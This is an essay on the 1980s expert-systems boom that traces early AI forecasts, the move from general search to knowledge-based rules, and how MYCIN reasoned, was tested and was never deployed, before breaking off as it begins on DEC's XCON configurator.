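# The expert-systems boom of the 1980s and what it claimed about machine intelligence

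## What AI researchers expected before 1980

An expert system is a computer program that does one specialist task, such as diagnosing blood infections or checking orders for computer parts, by applying rules that its builders took from human experts. Researchers at Stanford and a few other places built the early ones from the late 1960s. Around 1980, companies and governments began to spend heavily on them. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, notes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, that at the peak the phrase "expert systems" appeared in print about as often as "artificial intelligence" (AI), the field they came from. The market collapsed at the end of the 1980s.

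For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) read many of the old forecasts in their original context. He thought that hype about generally intelligent machines peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mostly about useful products with a narrow purpose, though he called the evidence on the 1980s mixed. If he is right, the collapse of the expert-systems market is weak evidence about forecasts of a thinking machine, although some people take it as a warning that today's AI forecasts, like earlier ones, are probably too optimistic.

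Checking what AI researchers expected requires separating some claims that people mixed together at the time. Human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means a machine that can do roughly the whole range of mental work people can do. A general claim is that machines will match people across most mental tasks, with or without a date. A narrow claim is that a program will do a named task well enough to be worth buying, such as configuring computer orders with fewer mistakes than the staff make. An economy-wide claim is that AI will transform industry, employment or war, whether or not any machine is generally intelligent. Someone can believe that software will put half the country's clerks out of work and also think HLMI is centuries away.

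### Why the founders trusted general methods

The field got its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for it, and the foundation gave $7,500, according to the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The four conjectured in their proposal that people could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought ten people could make a significant advance on at least one of these goals in two months.

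The work that followed at MIT, Stanford and the Carnegie Institute of Technology (later Carnegie Mellon) was mostly symbolic. Programs held symbols that stood for things in the world and manipulated them by explicit rules. The central technique was search. A program started from a given situation, tried the permitted moves, then tried the moves those made possible, and continued until some sequence reached the goal. Because trying everything takes too long, researchers added heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out promising moves but are sometimes wrong. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw wrote an early example, the Logic Theorist, which looked for proofs of theorems in logic. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) traces Newell's work from that program onward, including the General Problem Solver.

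Nothing in this recipe is specific to logic. Anything that a programmer can write down as situations, moves and a goal is open to the same treatment, so a better search method looked like progress on every problem at once. The founders also thought people worked this way. When Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, set out what such a theory should do, they asked it to predict how a person would perform on a given task and to name the processes involved. Chess encouraged them further. Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's, and the writer Pamela McCorduck later recalled, in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, that the young researchers of the 1950s and 60s believed that to get to the essence of great chess was to get to the core of human thought. (Brilliant chess players who are ordinary at everything else might have given them pause.)

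*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) argues that the Dartmouth proposal, though wrong, would have looked like the best estimate available at the time. The researchers who wrote it had long records of taking messy problems, building simple models of them and turning those models into working machines. Computers were already doing arithmetic that only highly skilled people could do, and nobody yet had good reason to suspect that parsing an English sentence was much harder. But there were grounds for doubt even then. The IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine had to assume that most of what the brain does is waste. The early successes might also have been the easy ones. The paper attributes the error to the group's belief that, because they could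 capture some of their informal understanding of ideas like abstraction in a formal model, they could capture the rest.

### The forecasts, from 1957 to 1972

On 14 November 1957, Simon gave a talk he had prepared with Newell at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. They published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They argued that operations research, the mathematical study of business and military decisions, did well on well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure. It had made little headway with the ill-structured problems that fill an executive's day, such as how to word a sick-leave policy or judge the quality of a school system. They said heuristic programs would soon change that. As evidence they cited a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, their own theorem prover, a computer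 that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, another that played checkers fairly well, and one at the University of Illinois that composed music. They admitted that successful examples were still very few.

Simon then forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements by then. He set no such deadline for his more general claim, that machines would come to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, and said only that this would happen in "a visible future". *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, reprints much of the talk and points out that the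 chess forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. That was thirty years after Simon's deadline.

Colleagues objected at once to Simon and Newell's forecasts. The mathematician Richard Bellman's *Letter to the Editor* (1958) proposed a "Principle of Optimism" for people who make predictions, which was never to make negative ones. Simon and Newell's reply addressed charges that the forecasts were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. According to Garvey's *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018), they thought it their duty to warn society's intellectual leaders about something only a decade away. About 1966, with most of that decade gone, Klahr and Leavitt's *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs* reported that heuristic programs were present in universities but not yet much apparent in industry, and that computers had hardly affected the jobs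 of top managers. Klahr and Leavitt still expected the spurt in heuristic programs to come in a few years.

In 1960, Simon made his most quoted forecast, that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser shows that this was part of an argument about jobs, though quoted alone it reads as a prediction of HLMI by 1980. Simon was applying the economists' doctrine of comparative advantage, by which people do the work where the machines' lead over them is smallest. He expected people to keep jobs in rough surroundings (driving earth-moving equipment, for instance), some kinds of loosely defined problem solving, and face-to-face services. He also expected them to be only somewhat less involved in the day-to-day work of organisations. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have had HLMI in mind.

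That seems too kind to Simon. The context softens his claim about employment across the economy, which was mild, but not his claim about what machines would be able to do, which was bold and general. Suppose a machine does accounts a hundred times as fast as a person and drives a digger twice as fast. While machines are scarce, it is still more profitable to put the machine on the accounts and the person on the digger. So people can keep their jobs even when machines are able to do all of them, and Simon distinguished what was true "technologically" from what was true "economically" in that passage. RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) draws the same distinction in its abstract, which says that as programming problems are solved, the choice between man and computer depends less on feasibility and more on economics. Another of Haigh's columns, *There Was No ‘First AI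 Winter’*, quotes Simon in 1960 expecting machines to be technically able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years, and expecting someone to duplicate the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade.

Others at the time were more worried about jobs. Garvey describes a wave of alarm in the early 1960s over "cybernation", a blend of the words cybernetics and automation. President Kennedy called unemployment caused by technology the major domestic challenge of the decade, and a US government bibliography listed more than 800 publications on the theme from 1956 to 1963. Garvey thinks the AI pioneers' promises contributed directly to the alarm.

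I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, went further than Simon in his forecasts about machines. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed that such a brain would be built within a century, which he thought more likely than not. Such a machine could design a better one, and he foresaw an "explosion" after which machines would take over every problem in science and technology. In 1962 he thought the hard step would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equivalent to a baby would cost many times more, but one equivalent to a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than the baby, and it could then be taught how it was built and asked for an improved design. He put the date at 1978 and the cost at about $500 million,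 give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he said only that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, was more probable than not within the twentieth century, and in 1970 he put it at about 1994, plus or minus ten years. Although the machines in these forecasts differ a little, his central date moved from 1979 to 1994 in eleven years, and the expected wait grew from 20 years to 24.

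Minsky said in 1961, when he was 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and that he believed Simon agreed. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Both statements are well documented, but a third, which is often quoted, is doubtful. In November 1970 Life magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It quoted Minsky as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, and genius level a few months later. Muehlhauser collects the reasons to distrust the quotation. Minsky vehemently denied it when he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and in a later interview called it made up. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article,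 told McCorduck that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed Shakey could roam the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

What Minsky thought in 1970 remains unclear. He later said that he had shared McCarthy's joking forecast of an intelligent system in "four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing it is from 1981, and McCarthy's own earliest recorded version is from 1977. The rebuttal might help, but Muehlhauser did not know whether anyone still had a copy. The quotation should not count as a forecast, but the general claim Minsky published, with a date of about a generation, should.

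The same few names dominate every list of early forecasts, partly because few other researchers made any. Most early papers in the field do not predict how fast it would progress. Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. The psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, who soon afterwards ran the Pentagon office that paid for much of AI research, reported in 1960 an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. In a 1965 report for RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described AI as a cycle of early success, lofty claims and unexpected difficulty. Armstrong and colleagues judge him astonishingly prescient for an outsider.

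A 1972 survey by Donald Michie, who led the AI laboratory at Edinburgh, gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. He received answers from 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field on when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of the respondents, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that (the percentages are rounded). So about a quarter were roughly as optimistic as Simon and Minsky, and the median respondent expected human-level intelligence some time between 1992 and 2022. Nobody seems to have asked how confident they were. Muehlhauser knew of no other such survey until 2005, so there is no known poll of what researchers expected during the expert-systems boom.

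### From general methods to knowledge

What had gone wrong with general search is a matter of arithmetic. Take a problem that offers three possible moves at every step and has its solution twenty steps away. One step leads to 3 situations, two steps to 9, and twenty steps to

$$3^{20} = 3{,}486{,}784{,}401.$$

If a problem offers three choices at each step and the solution lies twenty steps away, there are about 3.5 billion situations to search. A computer that examines a thousand a second needs about 40 days to get through them. If the solution lies forty steps away, the number is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ and the same computer needs some 385 million years. Faster hardware barely helps, since a machine a thousand times as fast gets only about six steps deeper in the same time. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. It is much worse in chess, for which the programmers' magazine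 Dr. Dobb's gives Shannon's figure of 10¹²⁰ possible games.

If the program can reliably discard one of the three moves at each step, it faces 2²⁰ situations, about a million, and finishes in under 18 minutes. If it can discard two of the three, it goes directly to the answer. In medicine or chemistry, the ability to rule out moves this reliably comes mostly from knowledge of the field.

Researchers first tried to simplify the world their programs had to handle. Under Minsky's direction, students at MIT wrote programs for "microworlds" simple enough to search. The most famous, SHRDLU, came from Terry Winograd's 1971 thesis. It could discuss a simulated table of coloured blocks in typed English and move the blocks on request. As Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the well-known dialogue and that the program was never robust even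 among its blocks. The techniques did not carry over to wider conversation. Meanwhile, theorists showed that many of AI's key problems were NP-complete or worse, which means, roughly, that no known method stays fast on every case as the problem grows.

Feigenbaum instead relied on specialized knowledge. With the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, he built Dendral, a program that proposed the structure of a chemical compound from its formula and its mass spectrum (a record of the masses of its fragments). Dendral depended on chemists' knowledge and contained no knowledge of other subjects. In a leading 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich wrote that one of the few hard results of the field's first twenty years was that intelligence requires knowledge. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, quoted by Muehlhauser, wrote in 1995 that the field moved from general problem-solving systems to expert programs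 during the 1970s, partly because building general systems had proved "very hard".

Nilsson's account makes the move to narrow systems sound like a retreat, and for many researchers it probably was. But according to Garvey, Feigenbaum thought that modelling what specialists know was the key to intelligent machines. So a researcher in 1980 could build narrow, useful programs and still hold a general belief about intelligence.

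### Whether the 1970s were an AI winter

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after disappointed expectations. In the usual account, the first began around 1973. The field had already suffered a setback in 1966, when an official American committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The government then cancelled its funding for the work. Later, the British Science Research Council commissioned a report on AI from Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician. Lighthill approved of industrial automation and brain research but opposed funding a general science of machine intelligence to join them. After his report, the government ended support for AI research in all but two British universities.

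In the United States, the Pentagon's research agency ARPA, the field's main funder, also cut back. The roboticist Hans Moravec, quoted by Garvey, remembered researchers caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration." By his account, they had delivered much less than they promised, felt unable to promise less in the next proposal, and so promised more. Some, he said, saw contracts of two million dollars a year shrink to almost nothing.

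In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, Haigh disputes the story. By his count, SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. It had 3,500 by the middle of 1978, after what were supposedly the worst years of the winter. The association as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books through the decade. Haigh adds that the Council had commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify taking money away from Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, and that it remains unclear how an attack on one controversial laboratory could have set off an international collapse. The people who lost ARPA contracts worked at a few famous places, and the same people later gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs.

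His figures, which he offers as a first step, are good evidence that interest did not fall, but they do not measure funding. The best evidence on funding against a general winter comes from Nilsson, who calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" and thinks the promise of important applications kept overall government and industry funding up. The cuts at the leading laboratories and in Britain were real, and so was a loss of confidence. Danny Hillis, a computer designer, recalled that the MIT laboratory was growing explosively when he was a freshman in 1974. When he joined it as a graduate student a few years later, the simple demonstrations had turned out to be only simple demonstrations. By the definition above, a few laboratories and one country had a winter, but the field as a whole did not.

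Funding terms also changed. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from funding work with no direct military purpose, and the agency, renamed DARPA, began to attach more conditions to its grants. Researchers with a program that did a chemist's or a doctor's job could justify their funding more easily than those still looking for general laws of thought.

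## How an expert system reasons

Once researchers had decided that a program needs a specialist's knowledge, they had to choose how to store it. Most builders of expert systems chose the production rule, an if-then statement whose actions the program carries out when its conditions hold. Newell had brought production rules into AI as a way to model human thinking. Feigenbaum talked with him at Stanford in the 1960s and then began urging colleagues to put chemists' knowledge into Dendral as rules. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984), traces this history. The book is a retrospective of some 750 pages on MYCIN, a Stanford program that diagnosed blood infections and recommended drugs for them. MYCIN is a good system to examine because its builders wrote frankly about what had gone wrong.

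### The parts

An expert system has a knowledge base, which holds the rules and facts about the task, and an inference engine, a general program that chooses rules from the knowledge base and applies them. It also has a working memory, which holds everything the program has received or concluded about the current case. Many systems add an explanation facility, which shows the user the rules that led to a question or conclusion.

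An ordinary program mixes knowledge of the subject with instructions about what to do next. To change the treatment for one infection, someone has to find every line that depends on it and check that the program still works. MYCIN's inference engine contained no medical knowledge, and its builders meant each rule to be a separate piece of that knowledge, which a doctor could read, correct or delete without changing the others. MYCIN eventually had between 450 and 500 rules, and about 1,000 further facts in tables.

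Each entry in MYCIN's working memory named an object, one of its attributes, a value for that attribute, and a number from -1 to 1 for how certain the entry was. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives examples, including two entries about the same organism, one identifying it as *Pseudomonas* with a certainty of 0.8 and the other as *E. coli* with 0.15. Another entry has the value "yes" for whether the patient has burns, with a certainty of -1, which means the patient definitely has none.

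### Forward and backward chaining

These four rules, invented for illustration, advise someone whose central heating has failed:

- *Lost water*: if the radiators are cold and the pressure gauge reads below one bar, conclude that the system has lost water.
- *Plumber*: if the system has lost water and there is a damp patch under a pipe, recommend calling a plumber.
- *Boiler out*: if the radiators are cold and the pilot light is out, conclude that the boiler is not firing.
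- *Gas company*: if the boiler is not firing and the gas cooker will not light either, recommend calling the gas company.

In forward chaining, an expert system reasons from known facts to conclusions. Suppose the working memory starts with four facts: the radiators are cold, the gauge reads 0.4 bar, there is a damp patch under a pipe, and the pilot light is out. The inference engine then repeats the recognise-act cycle. It compares every rule with the working memory and lists the rules whose conditions all hold. It picks one and carries out its action, which usually adds a fact to the working memory. Then it starts again, because the new fact may satisfy the conditions of another rule.

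In the first cycle, *Lost water* and *Boiler out* both qualify, so the engine needs a way to choose between them. It might take the earliest rule, the one with the most conditions, or the one that uses the newest facts. If it takes the earliest, *Lost water* adds the fact that the system has lost water. In the second cycle, the engine skips *Lost water*, which it has already applied to these facts, and applies *Plumber*, whose conditions now hold. In the third, *Boiler out* adds the fact that the boiler is not firing. In the fourth, no rule qualifies, because nobody has recorded whether the cooker lights, and the engine stops with the advice to call a plumber. XCON, the system that configured computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), ran forward in this way with far more rules.

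Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion and works back to the facts it requires. Suppose the working memory is empty and the goal is to find out whom to call. Two rules recommend calling someone, and the engine tries *Plumber* first. That rule requires the system to have lost water, so the engine makes this a subgoal and tries *Lost water*, the rule that could establish it. No rule concludes anything about cold radiators or pressure gauges, so the engine asks the householder. The radiators are cold, but the gauge reads 1.5 bar, so *Lost water* fails. *Plumber* therefore fails too, and the engine doesn't need to ask about damp patches. It then tries *Gas company*, works back to *Boiler out*, asks about the pilot light and then the cooker, and recommends calling the gas company if neither will light.

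Given the same rules and facts, both methods reach the same conclusions, but they differ in which facts the program has to collect. If a customer's order is already on file, the program can start from all of it with no extra work. If the program has to ask a busy doctor for each fact, it is better to ask only the questions that bear on the goal.

### Dendral and MYCIN

Dendral, begun in the mid-1960s, generated candidate structures for a compound and tested them against the data. Some of its chemistry was written as rules, but much remained in ordinary program code. In his *Foreword* to the MYCIN book, Newell calls MYCIN the "granddaddy of expert systems" and adds that the Stanford laboratory preferred to give Dendral the title. Dendral came first, but MYCIN's builders thought no earlier program had kept so much specialised knowledge so clearly separate from the reasoning procedures.

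MYCIN began in 1972 as a plan for a program that would flag bad antibiotic prescriptions. Stanley Cohen, head of clinical pharmacology at Stanford's medical school, had built a system that warned of dangerous drug interactions, and he, Bruce Buchanan and a medical student, Edward Shortliffe, wanted a similar one for antibiotics. They soon realised that a program able to recognise bad prescriptions would need to be an expert on good ones, and could therefore simply give advice. A monitoring system would also have needed connections to three separate Stanford computers, while a consulting program could ask the doctor for the data.

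Rule 36, a typical MYCIN rule, concludes with a certainty factor of 0.6 that an organism grown from a patient's sample is *Bacteroides* if it is gram-negative (a result from a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (able to grow without oxygen). MYCIN had the names of 120 organisms, and its builders compared its work to going through a fixed list and gathering evidence for and against each one.

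MYCIN chained backward, working from a goal to the facts needed to reach it. In one consultation that van Melle reproduces, the goal was to determine which organisms needed treatment. Rule 90 could settle this, but it depended partly on whether the organism was causing significant disease. Rule 32 gave strong evidence of significant disease (0.9) if the sample came from a sterile site and the organism was not a contaminant. Rule 39 gave weak evidence of contamination (0.4) if a blood culture contained a gram-positive organism and the laboratory had added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin. MYCIN could not determine from its rules whether the laboratory had added the enzyme, so it asked the doctor.

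A doctor could type WHY to ask why MYCIN needed a piece of information. In one example, MYCIN displayed rule 39 and marked which of its conditions it had already established. A second WHY brought up rule 32, and a third brought up rule 90. The doctor could also type HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion. To do this, the program needed only a record of the rules it had used or was trying. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, suggests that specialists and non-specialists alike are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. A doctor who acts on the advice is also legally responsible for it.

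These explanations could not go beyond the rules. If a doctor asked why a gram-negative anaerobic rod suggests *Bacteroides*, MYCIN could only repeat the rule, because it had no knowledge of the underlying biology. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN book, describes much of the system's knowledge as compiled. A specialist may know the chain of causes that leads from A to B, but the rule records only that A suggests B.

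With plain backward chaining, the program also asked silly questions, so the builders added several ways to prevent them. Before working on a rule's first condition, the engine checked whether information it already had ruled out any of the others. A special rule concluded that a male patient was not pregnant as soon as the doctor entered his sex. If the evidence for a condition did not rise above 0.2, the engine dropped the rule without asking about the remaining conditions. If the doctor did not know an answer, the engine ignored the rule that needed it and relied on others. Even so, a consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions, partly because MYCIN tried every relevant rule. One good answer was enough in the heating example, but a doctor choosing antibiotics must cover every organism that is likely or especially dangerous.

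### Certainty factors

Few rules of diagnosis hold every time, so each MYCIN rule had a certainty factor, a number from -1 to 1 that showed how strongly the evidence supported or opposed the conclusion. A factor of 1 meant the evidence proved the conclusion, -1 meant it ruled the conclusion out, and 0 meant it made no difference.

The facts that go into a rule can be uncertain too. MYCIN took the lowest factor among the rule's conditions and multiplied it by the rule's own factor. Suppose the staining result is certain (1.0), the rod shape is nearly so (0.9), and there is only moderate evidence that the organism is anaerobic (0.5). Rule 36 then supports *Bacteroides* with

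$$0.6 \times \min(1.0,\ 0.9,\ 0.5) = 0.30.$$

When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors *a* and *b*, MYCIN combined them as

$$a + b(1 - a),$$

and when one factor is positive and the other negative, as

$$\frac{a+b}{1-\min(|a|,|b|)}.$$

When two positive factors combine, the second closes part of the gap between the first and certainty. A rule with a factor of 0.6 leaves a gap of 0.4. A second rule, with a factor of 0.4, closes four tenths of that gap, and the total becomes 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. If a third rule opposes the conclusion with a factor of -0.5, the result is (0.76 - 0.5) / (1 - 0.5) = 0.52. The order makes no difference, since combining 0.6 with -0.5 first gives 0.2, and combining that with 0.4 also gives 0.52. Two negative factors combine the same way as two positive ones, with the signs reversed.

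These formulas give a sensible answer only if the pieces of evidence are separate. Suppose one rule supports a diagnosis with a factor of 0.6, and someone adds a second rule, also with 0.6, that describes the same sign in different words. The combined factor rises to 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84, although the doctor has no new evidence. A third such rule would raise it to about 0.94.

David Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1986) made precise the assumptions behind MYCIN's arithmetic. Shortliffe and Buchanan had originally defined certainty factors in terms of probabilities. For supporting evidence, the factor was the rise in a conclusion's probability divided by the largest rise possible, so evidence that raised the probability from 0.4 to 0.7 would have a factor of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. For opposing evidence, it was the fall divided by the largest fall possible.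 Heckerman showed that under this definition the order of the evidence matters. If the probability starts at 0.4, a factor of 0.7 followed by one of -0.5 brings it to 0.41, but the same factors in the opposite order bring it to 0.76. MYCIN's formulas for combining factors give the same result in either order, so they cannot follow from the definition.

He therefore began with the properties that the builders had wanted, such as that the order of the evidence should not matter and that a rule should have the same force whatever else the program has concluded. Infinitely many probability measures have these properties, and one of them gives MYCIN's combining formulas exactly. All of them require the pieces of evidence to be conditionally independent, which means that among patients with the infection, finding one sign must not make another more or less likely, and the same must hold among patients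 without it.

One of Heckerman's measures can be used to estimate the error from duplicate rules. Under this measure, a certainty factor of 0.6 raises a conclusion from even odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Two independent pieces of evidence of that strength raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If the second rule only restates the first, the odds should stay at 4 to 1.

MYCIN's builders deliberately wrote overlapping rules. A high fever and a high white-cell count both indicate how severe an infection is, and with a rule for each, MYCIN could still reach a conclusion if one result was missing. When both were present, nothing in the program stopped it from counting the same evidence twice. The builders' remedy was to check for overlaps when adding rules, combine related evidence into a single rule where possible, and lower the certainty factors on the rest. They admitted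 that this was not entirely satisfactory. The remedy also undermines the main attraction of rules, because anyone who adds one needs to know what the related rules contain.

Heckerman's analysis also rules out certainty factors wherever there are more than two mutually exclusive possibilities, and an organism in MYCIN could be any of 120. MYCIN's formula for passing uncertainty down a chain of rules has no probabilistic interpretation. In Heckerman's example, being an extrovert makes someone more likely to do social work, with a certainty factor of 0.4, and liking solo backpacking is evidence against being an extrovert. By common sense, learning that someone likes solo backpacking should lower the estimate that they do social work, but MYCIN's formula leaves it unchanged.

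It seems fair to call certainty factors wrong as probability theory but good enough for MYCIN's job. The builders came to treat a factor as a rough measure of how important it was to act on a conclusion, which combined how likely an organism was with the danger of leaving it untreated. Experts needed only four or five levels of strength, and changing a factor from 0.7 to 0.8 hardly mattered. MYCIN sorted organisms into groups and treated the leading ones, so small errors often left the prescription unchanged, though they could sometimes change it. Two rules at 0.1 combine to 0.19, just under the 0.2 cut-off, so counting a little overlapping evidence from a third rule could bring in an organism that MYCIN would otherwise have ignored.

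### The blinded test

Stanford's researchers tested MYCIN's advice several times. An early evaluation on blood infections gave encouraging results, but they were hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the computer and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979, described a better test using cases of meningitis, which the builders had since expanded the program to cover.

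A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The researchers wrote a detailed summary of each, up to the point where treatment began, and ran MYCIN on the summaries alone. Five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries, with no time limit and with any reference books they liked. Including MYCIN's prescription and the one the patient had received, each case had ten prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100, in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. A prescription counted as acceptable if it matched the judge's own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

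| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 (average 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
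| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest score, but it beat the best Stanford specialist by only two ratings out of 80. It tied with the doctors who had treated the patients on the number of cases that most judges found acceptable. Those doctors had often prescribed several broad-spectrum drugs at once where one or none would have been enough, and Yu and colleagues thought MYCIN was more selective. Their statistical test found a significant difference among the ten prescribers as a group, but that group included a student who scored 30%, so the result does not establish that MYCIN was better than the specialists. The 80 ratings also come from only ten patients.

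Everyone's scores were low partly because experts disagree. In one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the judges, but the other four wanted a second drug as well and rated penicillin alone unacceptable. The test supports the narrow claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists for difficult meningitis when someone gave it a careful summary of the case, which is still impressive for a few hundred rules. Haigh reports in his Communications of the ACM column that Feigenbaum still maintains that a few hundred well-chosen rules are enough to equal a skilled professional's decisions.

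### Why MYCIN stayed in the laboratory

MYCIN's builders had intended to test it on hospital wards, but they never did. They retired its knowledge of infections in 1978, the year before the blinded results were published. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, they call themselves naive for having thought that doctors would adopt a program just because it met a real need.

Much of the trouble was practical. Few doctors wanted to type answers to MYCIN's 50 or 60 questions, some of them about laboratory results already stored on another computer in the same building. A doctor who knew the key fact at the start had to wait for the program to ask for it. Phoning a specialist was easier. MYCIN ran only under a version of Lisp, the main programming language of AI research, that needed computers few hospitals or surgeries had. Rewriting it for smaller machines was a large job that nobody on the project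 wanted. It also covered too few infections to justify the cost. The doctors its builders saw every day worked at a teaching hospital and perhaps needed it least.

The MYCIN project also ran short of medical funding. Its builders felt that the agencies wanted programs ready for hospitals and seemed to think that copying textbook sentences into rules would produce clinical expertise. After three years of National Institutes of Health support, only the AI side of the project found funding, and by 1977 the medical collaborators were moving on. MYCIN's record therefore provides little evidence about whether doctors would have trusted a better-designed program.

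### EMYCIN, the first shell

If the inference engine contained no medicine, it ought to work with other rules. This idea led to EMYCIN, which was MYCIN without its medical rules. It was the first shell, an inference engine with an empty knowledge base for the user to fill, and companies later sold similar products. According to *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine*, another chapter of the MYCIN book, the main shift was to focus on the people who build new systems rather than those who use them, with the aim of making building quicker. By the time of van Melle's *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs* (1979), researchers had used EMYCIN to build systems in several areas of medicine and one of engineering. The subjects of the systems they built before and after that paper included lung-function tests, blood-clotting disorders, electronics and tax advice.

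Suppose someone uses EMYCIN to build a program that diagnoses faults in photocopiers. EMYCIN provides the backward chaining, the certainty-factor arithmetic, the WHY and HOW explanations and the tools for entering rules. *The Emycin Manual* (van Melle, Scott and colleagues) lists most of these as parts of the package. The builder still has to supply the possible faults, the attributes the program will reason about, and every rule with its certainty factor. A shell like EMYCIN suits many tasks because it contains no knowledge about any particular one, so MYCIN's skill with meningitis does not help the photocopier program.

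The engine was also less general than it looked. EMYCIN suited problems such as diagnosis, which have a fixed list of possible answers, a single snapshot of data and a limited vocabulary, but not planning or construction. The builders abandoned it as the basis for two programs, one that monitored patients over time and one that managed cancer treatment, because both needed tighter control over the order of steps. Even MYCIN needed special procedures to choose the fewest drugs that would cover all the likely organisms, because this meant comparing whole combinations. The builders saw a parallel with earlier attempts at a general problem solver and stressed that EMYCIN's generality was "strongly bounded".

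MYCIN's builders were somewhat surprised that a simple, well-known method of reasoning was enough for expert-level advice. It meant that MYCIN's performance came mostly from its rules, which supports Feigenbaum's view that knowledge matters more than clever search. Someone could go further and argue that a machine with enough rules about enough subjects would match people at most mental work. But MYCIN's rules did not carry over even to a different task in the same subject. The builders created a tutoring program, GUIDON, expecting that rules good enough to treat infections would also be good enough to teach medical students about them. They were wrong, because the rules left out the causes and strategies that students need to make sense of them.

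## XCON, the system that made the commercial case

In December 1978 John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, began work on XCON, an expert system that, unlike MYCIN, went into daily use. The system, which McDermott's papers call R1, checked and completed customers' orders for DEC computers. DEC was the main supplier of machines to AI laboratories in the 1970s, so some of its engineers already knew AI researchers, but it took on XCON because of a problem in its factories.

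### The task

Customers ordering a computer from DEC chose from a long list of options, and most orders were one of a kind. McDermott's technical report *R1* (1980) describes the job of configuring orders for the VAX-11/780, DEC's first VAX computer. A typical order had about 90 components, including cabinets, disk drives, circuit boards and cables. Someone had to make sure that nothing was missing and then decide where every part would go.

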